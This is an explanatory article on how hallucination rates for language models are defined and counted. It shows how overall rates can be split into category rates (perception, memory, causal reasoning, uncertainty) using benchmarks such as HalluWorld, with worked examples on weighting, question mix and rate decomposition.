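# Splitting an overall hallucination rate into separate scores for perception, memory, causal reasoning and uncertainty

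## What a hallucination rate counts

A language model hallucinates when its output contains a claim that is false according to a reference, such as a source document, a database or established facts. Its hallucination rate is the share of its answers that contain such a claim, or the share of its individual claims that are false.

The rate depends heavily on the reference that answers are checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Two researchers who differ only in their choice of reference might judge this reply differently. A summarisation researcher might call it a hallucination because it contradicts the passage,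 while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true.

Two older ways of dividing hallucinations are still in use, and they differ in what the output is checked against. Machine translation researchers were the first to use the term, for translations that had nothing to do with the source text. In summarisation, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) separated *intrinsic* hallucinations, which misrepresent something in the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which add something the source does not support. Its example is a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One machine summary called his rival Sadiq Khan a former mayor, which misrepresents the article. Another dated the election to 2016, which is correct but not in the article. The paper's count of hallucinations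 therefore includes some true statements, but over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed a different split for general-purpose assistants, whose errors are mostly factual. *Factuality* hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or cannot be checked against them. *Faithfulness* hallucinations depart from the user's instruction, the supplied context or the model's own earlier steps. The newer split has not replaced the older one. *HAD* (2025), which covers models that detect hallucinations, follows Huang and colleagues, while *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two splits as overlapping and the field as still lacking an agreed scheme.

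### The reference world, the view and the conflict rule

Liu and colleagues responded to this variety with a definition that requires anyone who reports a rate to specify the reference. Largely the same group then used this definition to build a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers, in *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026). The definition has three parts.

The *reference world* is the full set of facts and rules the evaluator uses to judge an answer. It can be a single article, a database, the files on a running computer, or a chess position and the rules of chess. The *view* is the part of that world the model is given. The *conflict rule* specifies which source takes precedence when two conflict.

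HalluWorld explains the parts with the example of an agent (a model that acts by issuing commands) that has to find a configuration file. If the agent sees the full directory listing, it may well name the right path. If it sees only part of the listing, it may make up a path. If an out-of-date log is added that contradicts what the agent can currently observe, it may name a different wrong path. The file is in the same place in every case. The partial listing limits what the agent can see, while the old log introduces a conflict, and the agent's answer is then wrong only because the evaluator has decided that current observation outranks old records. The example is hypothetical, but the gridworld part of HalluWorld, which uses small game-like maps, applies the same kind of rule by treating the agent's observation as correct when a notice board or signpost contradicts it.

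Liu and colleagues write the reference world as W = (S, H, R), where S is the set of possible states of the world, H is the set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs), and R is the set of rules that determine which combinations of state and history are admissible. For an input x, the view V(W, x) selects a part of those states and histories. Given a conflict rule P, a truth function T labels each elementary claim c as true, false or unknown. An output y contains a hallucination if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one c in C(y), the set of claims in y.

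The view can be empty even when the reference world is not. If a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature without supplying a document, a model that answers Haruki Murakami still hallucinates, because the winner in the official record is Jon Fosse.

A claim with the value "unknown" does not count as a hallucination. In another of the paper's examples, a retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country without a capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, that it lies on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million people. The first two claims are false, but the reference does not establish the population, so the third is unknown.

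The definition also excludes errors in deciding what to do. Suppose a payment page has only two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". An agent that tries to click a "Submit" button hallucinates, because its action implies that the button exists. An agent that reads the page correctly but clicks the wrong button makes a planning error. This distinction matters when comparing studies. Huang and colleagues count it as a faithfulness hallucination when a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital is Paris. Under the reference-world definition, this is a failure to follow instructions, because nothing in the reply is false.

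Most subjects, however, have no complete reference world. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a limited source fixed at a particular date instead, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. The rate then measures disagreement with that source, so any errors in the source carry over into the rate. HalluWorld mostly avoids this problem by using worlds small enough for a program to represent completely.

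### Answers, claims and conversations

An evaluator also has to choose what to count. Under the formal definition above, one false claim makes the whole output a hallucination, but the evaluator can just as well count individual claims or whole conversations.

In an invented example, two assistants, A and B, answer questions on a museum's website. Each holds five conversations of four answers, with five claims per answer, for a total of 20 answers and 100 claims. Assistant A makes six false claims, spread over four answers in three conversations. Assistant B confuses one exhibition with another and gets every claim wrong in two answers of a single conversation, for a total of ten false claims.

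| | False claims | Answers with a false claim | Conversations with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 6 of 100 (6%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Assistant B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

Assistant A's hallucination rate for the same output is 6%, 20% or 60%, depending on whether the unit counted is the claim, the answer or the conversation. Assistant B's rate is higher than A's by claims but lower by answers or conversations. Neither ranking is the correct one, because the relevant unit depends on how the output is used. The answer rate matters more to a visitor who reads a single answer and leaves, while the number of false claims matters more to an editor who has to repair the text.

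Answer length also affects the answer rate. If every claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, an answer with one claim is wrong 2% of the time and an answer with ten claims about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A model that gives long answers can therefore have a much higher answer rate than one that gives short answers, even if its individual claims are just as reliable. Errors may not be independent, as the example of assistant B shows, but longer answers are still clearly more likely to contain one.

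Counting claims solves this problem but creates another, because someone must first divide the text into claims. Liu and colleagues leave that decision to whoever designs the evaluation. Their own example shows how much it can change the rate. An article reports that a company, TechCorp, missed analysts' expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, and that its chief executive blamed supply-chain disruptions. The model's summary says the company exceeded expectations and the chief executive praised its strong performance despite supply-chain challenges. The paper lists three claims, two of them false, which gives a claim-level rate of 67%. But the summary also implies that there were supply-chain problems, which the article supports. Counting that as a fourth claim lowers the rate to 50%.

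The score also depends on whether unknown claims are counted. The Freedonia answer scores two out of three if the population claim stays in the denominator and two out of two if it is dropped (again calculated from the paper's verdicts). The evaluator should also judge hedged claims as hedged, since "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true".

Published hallucination rates use different units, so two of them may not be directly comparable. Maynez and colleagues report hallucinations in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries. That figure counts summaries with at least one unsupported stretch of text and doesn't measure how much of the text was unsupported.

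HalluWorld mostly avoids the choice. Its unit is the *probe*, a test question that belongs to one category and has a known answer. The answer is typically a yes or no, a number, a location or a short code, so each answer makes about one claim. The *overall rate* is the share of all probes on which the model hallucinates, and a *category rate* is the same share within one category. Every error counts equally, so a model that miscounts the balls in a room incurs the same penalty as one that invents a ball. The scoring is also slightly broader than the definition behind it, because Liu and colleagues explicitly decline to call every wrong answer a hallucination, but the benchmark counts every wrong answer to a probe as one.

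### Four failure categories and the compound probe

The benchmark's three parts add up to 1,718 probes, with 839 in gridworlds, 350 in chess and 529 about recorded sessions of an agent working at a Linux command line. Liu and colleagues sort the probes by what the model has to do to answer them. One gridworld example in the paper shows three of the categories in a single scene. The agent starts in a room with a grey boulder, moves the boulder and finds a grey key underneath. It takes the key, walks down a corridor to a locked grey door, opens the door and enters a room where a red ball is visible to the east.

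A *perception failure* is a false report about something present in the current input. For example, the input includes a visible red ball, but the model says no when asked whether one is visible. In HalluWorld, perception means reading, because the models receive only text. This may be a list of objects, a map made of letters and symbols, a chessboard typed out in characters, or raw terminal output. A model can therefore do well on these probes and still be very poor at interpreting photographs.

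A *memory failure* is a false report of something the model has to carry over from earlier input, such as what lay under the boulder at the start. This is also narrower than the everyday meaning. These probes don't test *stored knowledge*, which is facts the model picked up in training, like the name of a Nobel laureate. The earlier input may also still be available to the model. In the boulder scene, the whole story so far is in the text the model reads, so "remembering" means finding the relevant older passage. Other memory probes require more than that. In one from the chess part, the model gets a list of moves without a board and has to keep a running count to say how many black pieces were captured.

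A *causal failure* is a wrong account of what caused an event or what an action would cause. When the model is asked why it was able to open the grey door, the correct answer is that it had the grey key. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered that it had pushed the boulder, and o3-mini, another older OpenAI model, answered that the door was unlocked. Both had correctly recalled the key under the boulder but missed the red ball. One scene proves little about either model, but it shows that a model can get one kind of question right and another wrong, even when all the questions are about the same few lines of text.

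The older schemes would not have separated these errors. Denying that the ball is visible and claiming that the door was unlocked both contradict the supplied text, so Maynez and colleagues would call both errors intrinsic, and Huang and colleagues would call both unfaithful. HalluWorld separates them because it classifies false claims by the ability the question tests, while the older schemes classify them by the reference they contradict.

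An *uncertainty failure* is a definite answer to a question that the evidence does not settle. In one gridworld level, the agent stands in a hub beside four sealed rooms it has never observed and a notice board that describes them. When the evidence leaves a question about a sealed room open, the model should reply that it cannot determine the answer. This category fits the formal definition less neatly than the others, because a claim that the evidence leaves open seems to be unknown rather than false. HalluWorld resolves this by making "can't determine" the correct answer to such a probe, so any definite reply is wrong. The command-line part uses the label more loosely, since both of the uncertainty probes printed there as examples have a definite verdict, "contradicted", as the correct answer.

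Finally, a *compound probe* needs several of these abilities at once. In the chess part, the model receives the written record of a game more than fifty moves long, with no board, and has to name one legal move for the side whose turn it is. It must work out where every piece stands and then apply the rules to that position. In the printed example, only five moves are legal. Any legal move counts as correct, even a weak one. An illegal move implies something false about the board or the rules, but it does not show whether the model lost track of a piece early in the game or misapplied a rule at the end.

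## How one overall rate hides different failures

An overall hallucination rate is an average of the category rates in which each category counts according to its share of the test:

overall rate = sum over all categories of (share of items × category rate)

The overall rate is R = Σ wₖrₖ, where wₖ is the share of the test's probes in category k and rₖ is the rate in that category. Suppose 90% of the probes ask about the current input and 10% ask about earlier input. A model that gets 2% of the first group wrong and 40% of the second has an overall rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. A model that gets 5.8% wrong in both categories has the same overall rate.

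The formula holds only if every item belongs to exactly one category. HalluWorld meets this condition because it assigns each probe a category before any model answers. Schemes that label errors after the model answers often don't meet it. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), which covers models that interpret satellite and aerial images, allows several error labels per answer, so the subtype rates do not add up to the overall rate. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, without web search, had a 38.6% rate of reference errors and an 83.9% rate of content-grounding errors, where the cited source exists but does not support the claim. These rates sum to more than 100%, so they cannot be separate parts of one total.

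### Equal totals from opposite profiles

The chess part of HalluWorld has seven kinds of question, each asked about 50 positions. The model gets the board for five of them. Three of these are perception probes, such as whether a given pawn is defended, and two are causal probes, such as whether a player would be in check after a given move. The model does not get the board for the other two, which are a memory probe about captured pieces and a compound probe about legal moves.

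Liu and colleagues ran these questions in two versions, one without the FEN (a standard one-line code for a chess position) and one with a FEN that had two pieces swapped. The table shows two models' results on the version without a FEN. Both models were in thinking mode, writing out reasoning before they answered. The error counts and the last row were calculated from the published rates, and the memory rates fit 48 scored questions rather than 50.

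| Category | Questions | GPT-5.4-mini, errors | Claude Opus 4.6, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 150 | 11 (7.3%) | 34 (22.7%) |
| Causal | 100 | 13 (13.0%) | 48 (48.0%) |
| Memory | 48 | 36 (75.0%) | 1 (2.1%) |
| Compound | 50 | 18 (36.0%) | 3 (6.0%) |
| All questions | 348 | 78 (22.4%) | 86 (24.7%) |
| Average of the four rates | | 32.8% | 19.7% |

The two models have similar overall error rates but tend to fail on different kinds of questions. When the board is visible, GPT-5.4-mini gets 9.6% of questions wrong and Claude Opus 4.6 gets 32.8% wrong. Without a board, GPT-5.4-mini gets 55.1% wrong and Claude Opus 4.6 gets 4.1% wrong. GPT-5.4-mini is therefore the better choice for a program that comments on a position on the screen, and Claude Opus 4.6 is better for searching old game records. The same contrast appears in the version with the misleading FEN, where GPT-5.4-mini has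 error rates of 75.0% on memory and 19.0% on causal questions, compared with 6.2% and 46.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

This pair is an extreme case. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) gives a better idea of what is typical, although it measures accuracy rather than hallucination and its categories are subjects and skills rather than types of failure. It introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with labels on every question, and uses it to test 15 open-weight models. It compares pairs of models whose total accuracy on the English questions differs by at most five percentage points. The median difference in total accuracy was 1.24 points. It also calculates each pair's *profile gap*, the average absolute difference between the two models across the categories. The median profile gap was 4.70 points by subject and 5.02 by skill, and the largest was 8.46.

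The same calculation for the two chess models gives a profile gap of 38 points, although their totals are only 2.3 points apart. So models with similar totals usually differ moderately across categories, and occasionally by a lot, but they can also be nearly identical. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each made 219 errors in the 348 chess questions, and their rates are within eight points of each other in every category. Readers can't tell which of these situations applies without the category rates.

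### Counting every item or every category equally

The last row of the chess table reverses the order of the two models. The total above it is an *item-weighted average*, or micro-average, which counts every question equally, so larger categories have more influence. The last row is a *category-weighted average*, or macro-average, which counts every category equally. Perception makes up 43% of the chess questions and memory 14%, so the item-weighted average favours the model that is good at reading a board. In the category-weighted average, each counts for 25%.

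Counting categories equally gives a single memory probe about three times the influence of a single perception probe. It also makes the result depend on where the evaluator draws the category boundaries. Liu and colleagues treat the legal-move question as a compound probe in their results, but their appendix lists it under memory. If it moves to memory, there are three categories instead of four, and the category-weighted averages become 25.1% for GPT-5.4-mini and 24.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. A 13-point lead almost disappears, although the models' answers are the same. The item-weighted average does not change with how the evaluator groups the questions.

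The gridworld results contain a milder reversal. Kimi K2.6 has a lower overall hallucination rate than GPT-4o, 9.3% compared with 12.6%. But its hallucination rate for causal reasoning is 47.4%, the highest of the 15 models tested, while GPT-4o's is 29.0%. If all five categories count equally, Kimi averages 13.9% and GPT-4o 13.6%. That difference is too small to rank the two models, but Kimi no longer has the clear lead it had in the overall rate.

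Liu and colleagues attribute Kimi's total almost entirely to the causal category. This is doubtful, because each category contributes its rate multiplied by its share of the probes. The paper does not publish the gridworld shares, but they can be estimated from weights that reproduce the published totals. Weights of roughly 58% for compound probes and 11% for causal probes come within half a point of the total for each of the other 14 models. With these weights, compound probes contribute about as many of Kimi's errors as causal probes do, even though Kimi's compound rate is only 8.8%. The same weights give Kimi a total between 11% and 12% instead of the published 9.3%, so one of its published figures may be wrong. Its total would still be lower than GPT-4o's.

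A category rate is also an average, so it can hide differences in the same way. Two of the causal levels have a gate that locks again when the agent takes the key away. Kimi got 95% and 100% of the questions on these levels wrong, while GPT-4o got only 12.5% and 8.8% wrong. On the matching levels where the gate stays open, both models got at least half the questions wrong. The gap between their causal rates therefore comes largely from one rule that Kimi misapplies, which a reader couldn't tell from "47.4% causal" alone.

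In many benchmarks, the choice of average makes little difference to the overall ranking. *GENEB* (2026) compared the two averages for 40 models of genetic sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories. The rank correlation was 0.988, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In *TasteBench* (2026), a benchmark on predicting how foods taste, the correlation was lower, at 0.881, but the same model came first under both averages.

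But we can infer little from these figures about any particular pair of models. For the 18 models in HalluWorld's chess test, the correlation between the two orderings is also about 0.98 (calculated from the published rates). Yet GPT-5.4-mini with thinking drops from seventh place to ninth and Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking rises from eighth to sixth, so which of the two ranks higher depends on which average is used.

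Publishing both figures takes little work. *Gate AI* (2026), a security benchmark for language models that combines many datasets, reports both and treats a large gap between them as a sign that some datasets behave differently from the rest. Readers still need the category rates to find out where the difference lies.

### The mix of questions

The shares in the formula depend on the test's mix of questions. If an evaluator adds questions of a kind on which a model often hallucinates, its overall rate rises without any change in the model. In the chess example, about 28% of the questions hide the board. If that share rose above about 31%, with the mix of questions otherwise unchanged, Claude Opus 4.6 would have the lower overall rate.

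On the command-line part of HalluWorld, GPT-5.5 with thinking has the lowest overall rate of any model, at 5.9%, or 31 errors in 529 probes. Of those errors, 24 are on the uncertainty probes, which number about 104. The model makes only 7 errors on the 425 probes in the other four categories, a rate of 1.6%. Its overall rate therefore depends mainly on how many uncertainty probes the test contains.

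Liu and colleagues gave the five categories roughly equal coverage. That is a sensible design for comparing categories, but it is not an estimate of how often users ask questions that the evidence cannot settle. If such questions made up a share s of real use, and the category rates stayed the same, the expected overall rate would be

s × 23.1% + (1 − s) × 1.6%

For a tool whose users rarely ask such questions (s = 5%), this gives about 2.7%. For one used mainly to investigate incomplete logs (s = 40%), it gives about 10.2%, nearly four times as much. The published 5.9% isn't accurate for either tool.

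It is a strong assumption that the category rates stay the same. The recorded sessions came from GPT-4o-mini, a weak agent that Liu and colleagues chose because its sessions would be longer and messier. They also kept only probes rated at least four out of five for difficulty by the model that wrote them. Real questions may well be easier in every category. The two figures show only the effect of the mix. An organisation that wants a forecast for its own tool would also have to measure the category rates on its own questions.

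*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* tested the effect of the mix. It drew 100 sets of 1,000 questions in each of four ways: at random, evenly across subjects, and in the proportions of two well-known evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. On average, a model's mean accuracy was 3.39 points higher on the most favourable mix than on the least favourable in English, and 4.95 points higher in Korean. These shifts are much smaller than in the GPT-5.5 example. One likely reason is that, for a given model, the gap in difficulty between subjects is smaller than the gap between HalluWorld's uncertainty probes and its other probes.

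Matching the mix to the use can change which model a buyer chooses, even with shifts of this size, but it doesn't always. The paper compared a general test with one for a legal chatbot, made up of legal questions that required reasoning and a free-form answer, and the two best models swapped places. In a second test, for a guide to traditional Korean art, the same two models stayed on top and the changes came lower in the ranking.

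The mix of questions also matters when two tests appear to measure the same thing. According to the same paper, questions on the humanities and social sciences make up 25.5% of Chatbot Arena but more than half of MixEval and of MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. The Korean counterpart of MMLU consists mostly of science and technology questions. If a model scores worse on the Korean test, it may be weaker in Korean or in science, and you can't tell which from the two total scores.

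### A changed total from a changed test

The same problem arises over time. Vectara, a company that runs a public leaderboard of hallucination rates, asks models to summarise articles, then reports how many summaries its detection model flags. Nearly two years after launching the leaderboard, it replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 new ones. Many of these were longer, and about half were complex texts such as technical manuals. The rates rose sharply. Vectara had intended this, because the best models had become hard to tell apart, and it attributed the rise to the harder test. But someone who saw only a model's old and new rates might conclude that the model had become worse.

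Demographers face the same difficulty with death rates. A country with an ageing population can have a rising overall death rate while the death rate falls at every age. The US Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* describes two standard tools. *Standardization* recalculates the overall rates as if the populations had the same composition. *Decomposition* divides the difference between two overall rates into one part due to differences in composition and another due to differences in the rates within each group.

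Both tools work for hallucination rates. In a hypothetical example, a company tests its assistant in spring and autumn. The test has reading questions and open questions, and only the reading questions can be answered from the supplied document.

| | Spring: share of test | Spring: rate | Autumn: share of test | Autumn: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | 80% | 5% | 50% | 4% |
| Open questions | 20% | 30% | 50% | 24% |
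| Whole test | | 10% | | 14% |

The overall rate rises from 10% to 14%, although the rate in each category has fallen by a fifth. To standardize the comparison, the company applies the autumn rates to the spring mix: 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 24% = 8%. With the spring mix, the overall rate falls from 10% to 8%.

This suggests that better answers lowered the total by 2 points and the new mix raised it by 6. But the company could equally well start from the autumn mix. The spring rates would have given 17.5% on the autumn test, so now better answers account for a fall of 3.5 points and the mix for a rise of 7.5. The usual solution is to average the two calculations:

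mix part = Σ (change in share × average of the two rates)

rate part = Σ (change in rate × average of the two shares)

The mix part is −0.3 × 4.5% + 0.3 × 27% = +6.75 points. The rate part is 0.65 × (−1) + 0.35 × (−6) = −2.75 points. They sum to exactly the observed rise of 4 points.

For a tool already in use, the mix of questions may drift from day to day rather than change once. In *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, Vaupel and Canudas-Romo prove a formula that splits continuous change in an average into direct change and change in the mix, and they apply it to death rates in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. The same formula could be applied to a log of users' questions if someone sorted the questions into categories.

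When a total moves in the opposite direction from all of its parts, the reversal is called Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who studied such reversals in 1951. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), which deals with a related problem in training language models, distinguishes between observing a reversal and using the reversed figures to make a decision. Here, the 14% figure accurately describes the autumn test, but a company would be making a mistake if it went back to the spring version of its assistant because of that figure.

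The split assumes that a category contains the same kind of question in both tests. If the open questions were harder in autumn, the extra difficulty would raise the rate part and look like a decline in the assistant. For the same reason, the split would not fully explain the rise on Vectara's leaderboard. Vectara reports that models hallucinate more on complex articles than on simple ones, and more on long articles than on short ones. But it also changed the prompt at the same time, and the new prompt includes an instruction to keep summaries under 20% of the original length. A company that expects to revise its test can avoid much of this problem by keeping a set of old questions, with the old prompt, and running them alongside the new ones.

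Even when the test stays the same, an overall rate doesn't show which kinds of error have decreased. In the study that The Decoder describes, web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's reference errors from 38.6% to 7% and its content-grounding errors from 83.9% to 29.5%. An editor who knew only that search had greatly reduced hallucinations might stop checking whether sources support the claims attached to them, even though nearly 30% of the results still had that fault. Changes can also cancel out in the total, as when extra reasoning lowers a model's rate of perception hallucinations but raises its rate of causal ones.

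### When the total is enough

The overall rate is still useful. If the mix of questions in the test matches the mix in use, it estimates how often users will get a false answer, without a breakdown. If all errors are also equally harmful, the model with the lowest rate is the best choice on this criterion. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* describes total scores as essential for following progress in general. They work well for this as long as the test is fixed, because a rise in the overall rate then means that at least one category has become worse.

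The expected harm from errors is the sum of share × rate × harm per error over all categories, and it is proportional to the overall rate only when errors in every category are equally harmful. In the chess example, GPT-5.4-mini makes 24 errors on questions with a board and 54 on questions without one, while Claude Opus 4.6 makes 82 and 4, so GPT-5.4-mini makes fewer errors in total (78 against 86). But if an error on a question without a board is just 20% more harmful than one on a question with a board, Claude Opus 4.6 becomes the less harmful model (86.8 against 88.8, counting each error on a question with a board as 1). A difference that small would be hard to rule out in practice.

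Sometimes the same model ranks first however common or serious each kind of failure is. In the command-line test, GPT-5.5 with thinking has the lowest rate in every category, although o3 ties with it on uncertainty, so no choice of weights can put another model ahead of it. Its overall rate still ranges from 2.7% to 10.2% depending on the mix of categories. Readers can check whether one model leads in every category if the evaluator publishes the category rates.

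## Choosing the categories

Researchers categorize hallucinations in at least four ways, and the choice affects what a category's rate means. HalluWorld uses the ability that a question requires. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the stage at which the model failed: recalling stored knowledge, reasoning, or following instructions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors by whether the model can correctly answer a reworded version of the question. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) classifies them by whether they conflict with the input or with the model's training data.

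| Basis | Used by | Categories | What a labeller has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability the question demands | Liu and colleagues | Perception, memory, causal, uncertainty, compound | The question and the material supplied with it |
| Stage that failed | Wu and colleagues | Knowledge missing, knowledge error, reasoning error, instruction-following error | What the model knows and whether it can reason from it |
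| Effect of rewording | Kim and colleagues | Semantic illusion (some rewording gets the right answer), confabulation (none does), expressed uncertainty (not a hallucination) | The model's answers to several versions of the question |
| Relation to a source | Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic (conflicts with the input), extrinsic (conflicts with the training data) | The input and the training data |

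The terms *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* come from older research on summarisation, but Bang and colleagues redefine *extrinsic* in HalluLens. Their extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it.

Bang and colleagues also separate hallucinations from factual errors, using questions about the Summer Olympics as examples. A model whose training data end in September 2023 says that the latest Games were in Tokyo. After the 2024 Paris Games this answer is out of date, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it matches the training data. If the model names Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, the answer is an extrinsic hallucination. In a third example, a document places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true, but it is an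 intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

This definition is narrower than the reference-world definition, under which the Tokyo answer is a hallucination whenever the evaluator checks answers against the current record. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) attributes the reasoning behind the narrower definition to Augenstein and colleagues, who argued that an evaluator needs an outside authority to judge factual accuracy but only the evidence the model was supposed to use to judge hallucination.

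### One error under four schemes

One of HalluWorld's command-line sessions shows how much the schemes can differ. An agent has to fine-tune a language model with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. The agent writes a script that sets a parameter called alpha to 16, but the script crashes because the installed library does not accept a parameter with that name. The agent deletes alpha from the configuration and reruns the script. The script finishes this time, but the recorded results still list alpha as 16, left over from the earlier version.

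Suppose a model reads this session, and a user asks whether the configuration still sets alpha. The model says yes and gives the value as 16. Liu and colleagues don't report any model's answers for this session, so the error is hypothetical and the labels below are illustrative.

This is probably a memory failure if errors are classified by the ability the question demands, because the model has to recall an edit from earlier in the session. But if the latest output includes the final script, the same question tests perception. If the question asks the model to compare the script with the recorded results, it is a compound probe. The label therefore depends on the question and the layout of the input, not on the wrong answer.

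Liu and colleagues also label each command-line probe by the kind of mistake it is meant to catch. One label, *stale memory*, means relying on an outdated value instead of the most recent output, and it describes the alpha error well. They give this label to 187 of the 529 probes, but no category has more than about 108 probes. At least 79 stale-memory probes must therefore belong to categories other than memory, so "memory" can have two meanings even within a single benchmark.

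In PRISM's scheme, the alpha error looks like a reasoning error, because the model has all the facts it needs but fails to combine them. It can't be a memory error in that scheme, because Wu and colleagues use "memory" for stored knowledge. But the model might have given its answer because LoRA scripts commonly set such a parameter. That would fit PRISM's account of knowledge errors, in which stored knowledge overrides explicit evidence in the input. The answer would be worded the same way in both cases.

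The rewording scheme can label an error only after someone asks the question again in other words. If any version gets the right answer, the error is a semantic illusion. If the model confidently repeats the mistake every time, it is a confabulation, which Kim and colleagues think is caused by missing or inaccessible knowledge. That explanation doesn't fit well here, because the fact the model needed is in the input. They tested the scheme only on questions that models answer from stored knowledge, so applying it to a terminal session goes beyond their evidence.

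Finally, the error seems to be intrinsic, because the answer contradicts the script. But the recorded results, which are also part of the input, support the answer. Bang and colleagues say that a claim is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. They do not extend this rule to the input, and they list self-contradictory inputs as a possible cause of intrinsic hallucinations. Two labellers could therefore disagree about whether the answer is a hallucination. They need a rule for conflicts within the input, such as "the current script outranks recorded results".

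### What researchers separate in practice

Kim and colleagues reviewed the definitions of hallucination in all 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Of these papers, 35% define a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error however confidently the model states it, 21% as output that is unfaithful to a supplied text, and 4% as output that contradicts itself. Two hallucination rates from this literature may therefore differ simply because only one includes hedged errors.

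Some of these classifications are debatable. The audit puts HalluLens, one of the 91 papers, under "any factual error", even though Bang and colleagues explicitly exclude errors that match the training data. The percentages are therefore best treated as approximate, but the definitions clearly vary.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Of these, 23 (95.8%) said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four (16.7%) said their own work did so. Respondents also selected the dimensions that matter most for categorising hallucinations, and could choose several. Nineteen (79.2%) chose knowledge availability, meaning whether the model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has. Eighteen (75.0%) chose causal origin, meaning whether the error comes from the training data or arises while the model is generating its answer. Few chose task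 type or the kind of input (8.3% to 16.7%).

Among the 24 respondents, the gap between the two leading dimensions is one person. The 95% confidence interval for the 79.2% figure is about 60% to 91% (Wilson's method), and even that range assumes the volunteers are typical of the field. However, the respondents answered before they saw the proposed scheme, which removes one source of bias.

The survey supports the rewording test only indirectly. The test directly measures sensitivity to the prompt, which was in a middle group of dimensions, each chosen by between 41% and 50% of authors. Kim and colleagues argue that the test also shows whether knowledge is available, which is what most authors wanted to know. Their argument is reasonable for questions about general knowledge, but the survey provides no evidence for it.

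### Four criteria for a usable scheme

The survey shows what researchers find interesting, but a category breakdown also has to work in practice. Four criteria are useful for comparing schemes:

- A labeller can decide the category from evidence that is actually available.
- The categories cover the errors that matter for the intended use.
- There is a rule for errors that fit more than one category.
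- Errors in different categories call for different remedies.

HalluWorld does best at assigning categories from available evidence, because its designers choose a category for each question before any model answers. They still have to use judgement, as the inconsistent labelling of the legal-move question in chess shows. HalluLens is easy to apply to intrinsic errors, since a labeller can read the input. For extrinsic errors, the labeller would need to know the training data, which most developers do not publish. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models were trained on it. They also ask about invented things, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, because no training data could support a description of them.

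PRISM's labels are harder to assign because they refer to what the model "possesses", which a wrong answer rarely reveals. Wu and colleagues therefore choose questions intended to isolate one failure each, which makes their scheme more convincing for a purpose-built test than for a log of users' conversations. The rewording scheme needs only the model's behaviour, but the evaluator must be able to query the same model again, so an organisation couldn't use it on last year's complaints if the developer has since withdrawn the model. The label also depends on which rewordings the evaluator tries. Another rewording can change the label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge.

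None of the schemes covers everything. HalluWorld's five categories don't include errors of stored knowledge, which may be the most familiar kind of hallucination. HalluLens deliberately leaves out outdated facts, so an evaluator whose users need current information has to count those separately. PRISM includes both stored knowledge and reasoning, but it also includes failures that involve no false claim. Of its 2,442 instruction-following questions, 616 are about length limits alone, and breaking a length limit is not a hallucination under the reference-world definition. The rewording scheme gives every wrong answer exactly one label, but only if the question has a known right answer.

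A benchmark may also define categories that it does not test. HalluLens defines both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, but its three new tasks test only extrinsic ones: short questions based on Wikipedia, longer answers based on Wikipedia, and questions about things that do not exist. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* therefore added a separate dataset, RAGTruth, in which people had marked the hallucinated words in answers based on supplied documents.

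The rewording scheme also has the clearest rule for overlap. If the model answers any version of the question correctly, the error is a semantic illusion, even if the model expressed uncertainty on others. If it answers none correctly but expresses uncertainty at least once, the label is expressed uncertainty. Every other error is a confabulation. PRISM's definitions imply a similar order, because an error counts as a reasoning error only if the model has the necessary facts, and as an instruction-following error only if its knowledge and reasoning are both sound. But PRISM's two knowledge categories overlap. A model that names Tokyo as the latest host city has outdated information, which is a knowledge error, and lacks the current information, which is missing knowledge.

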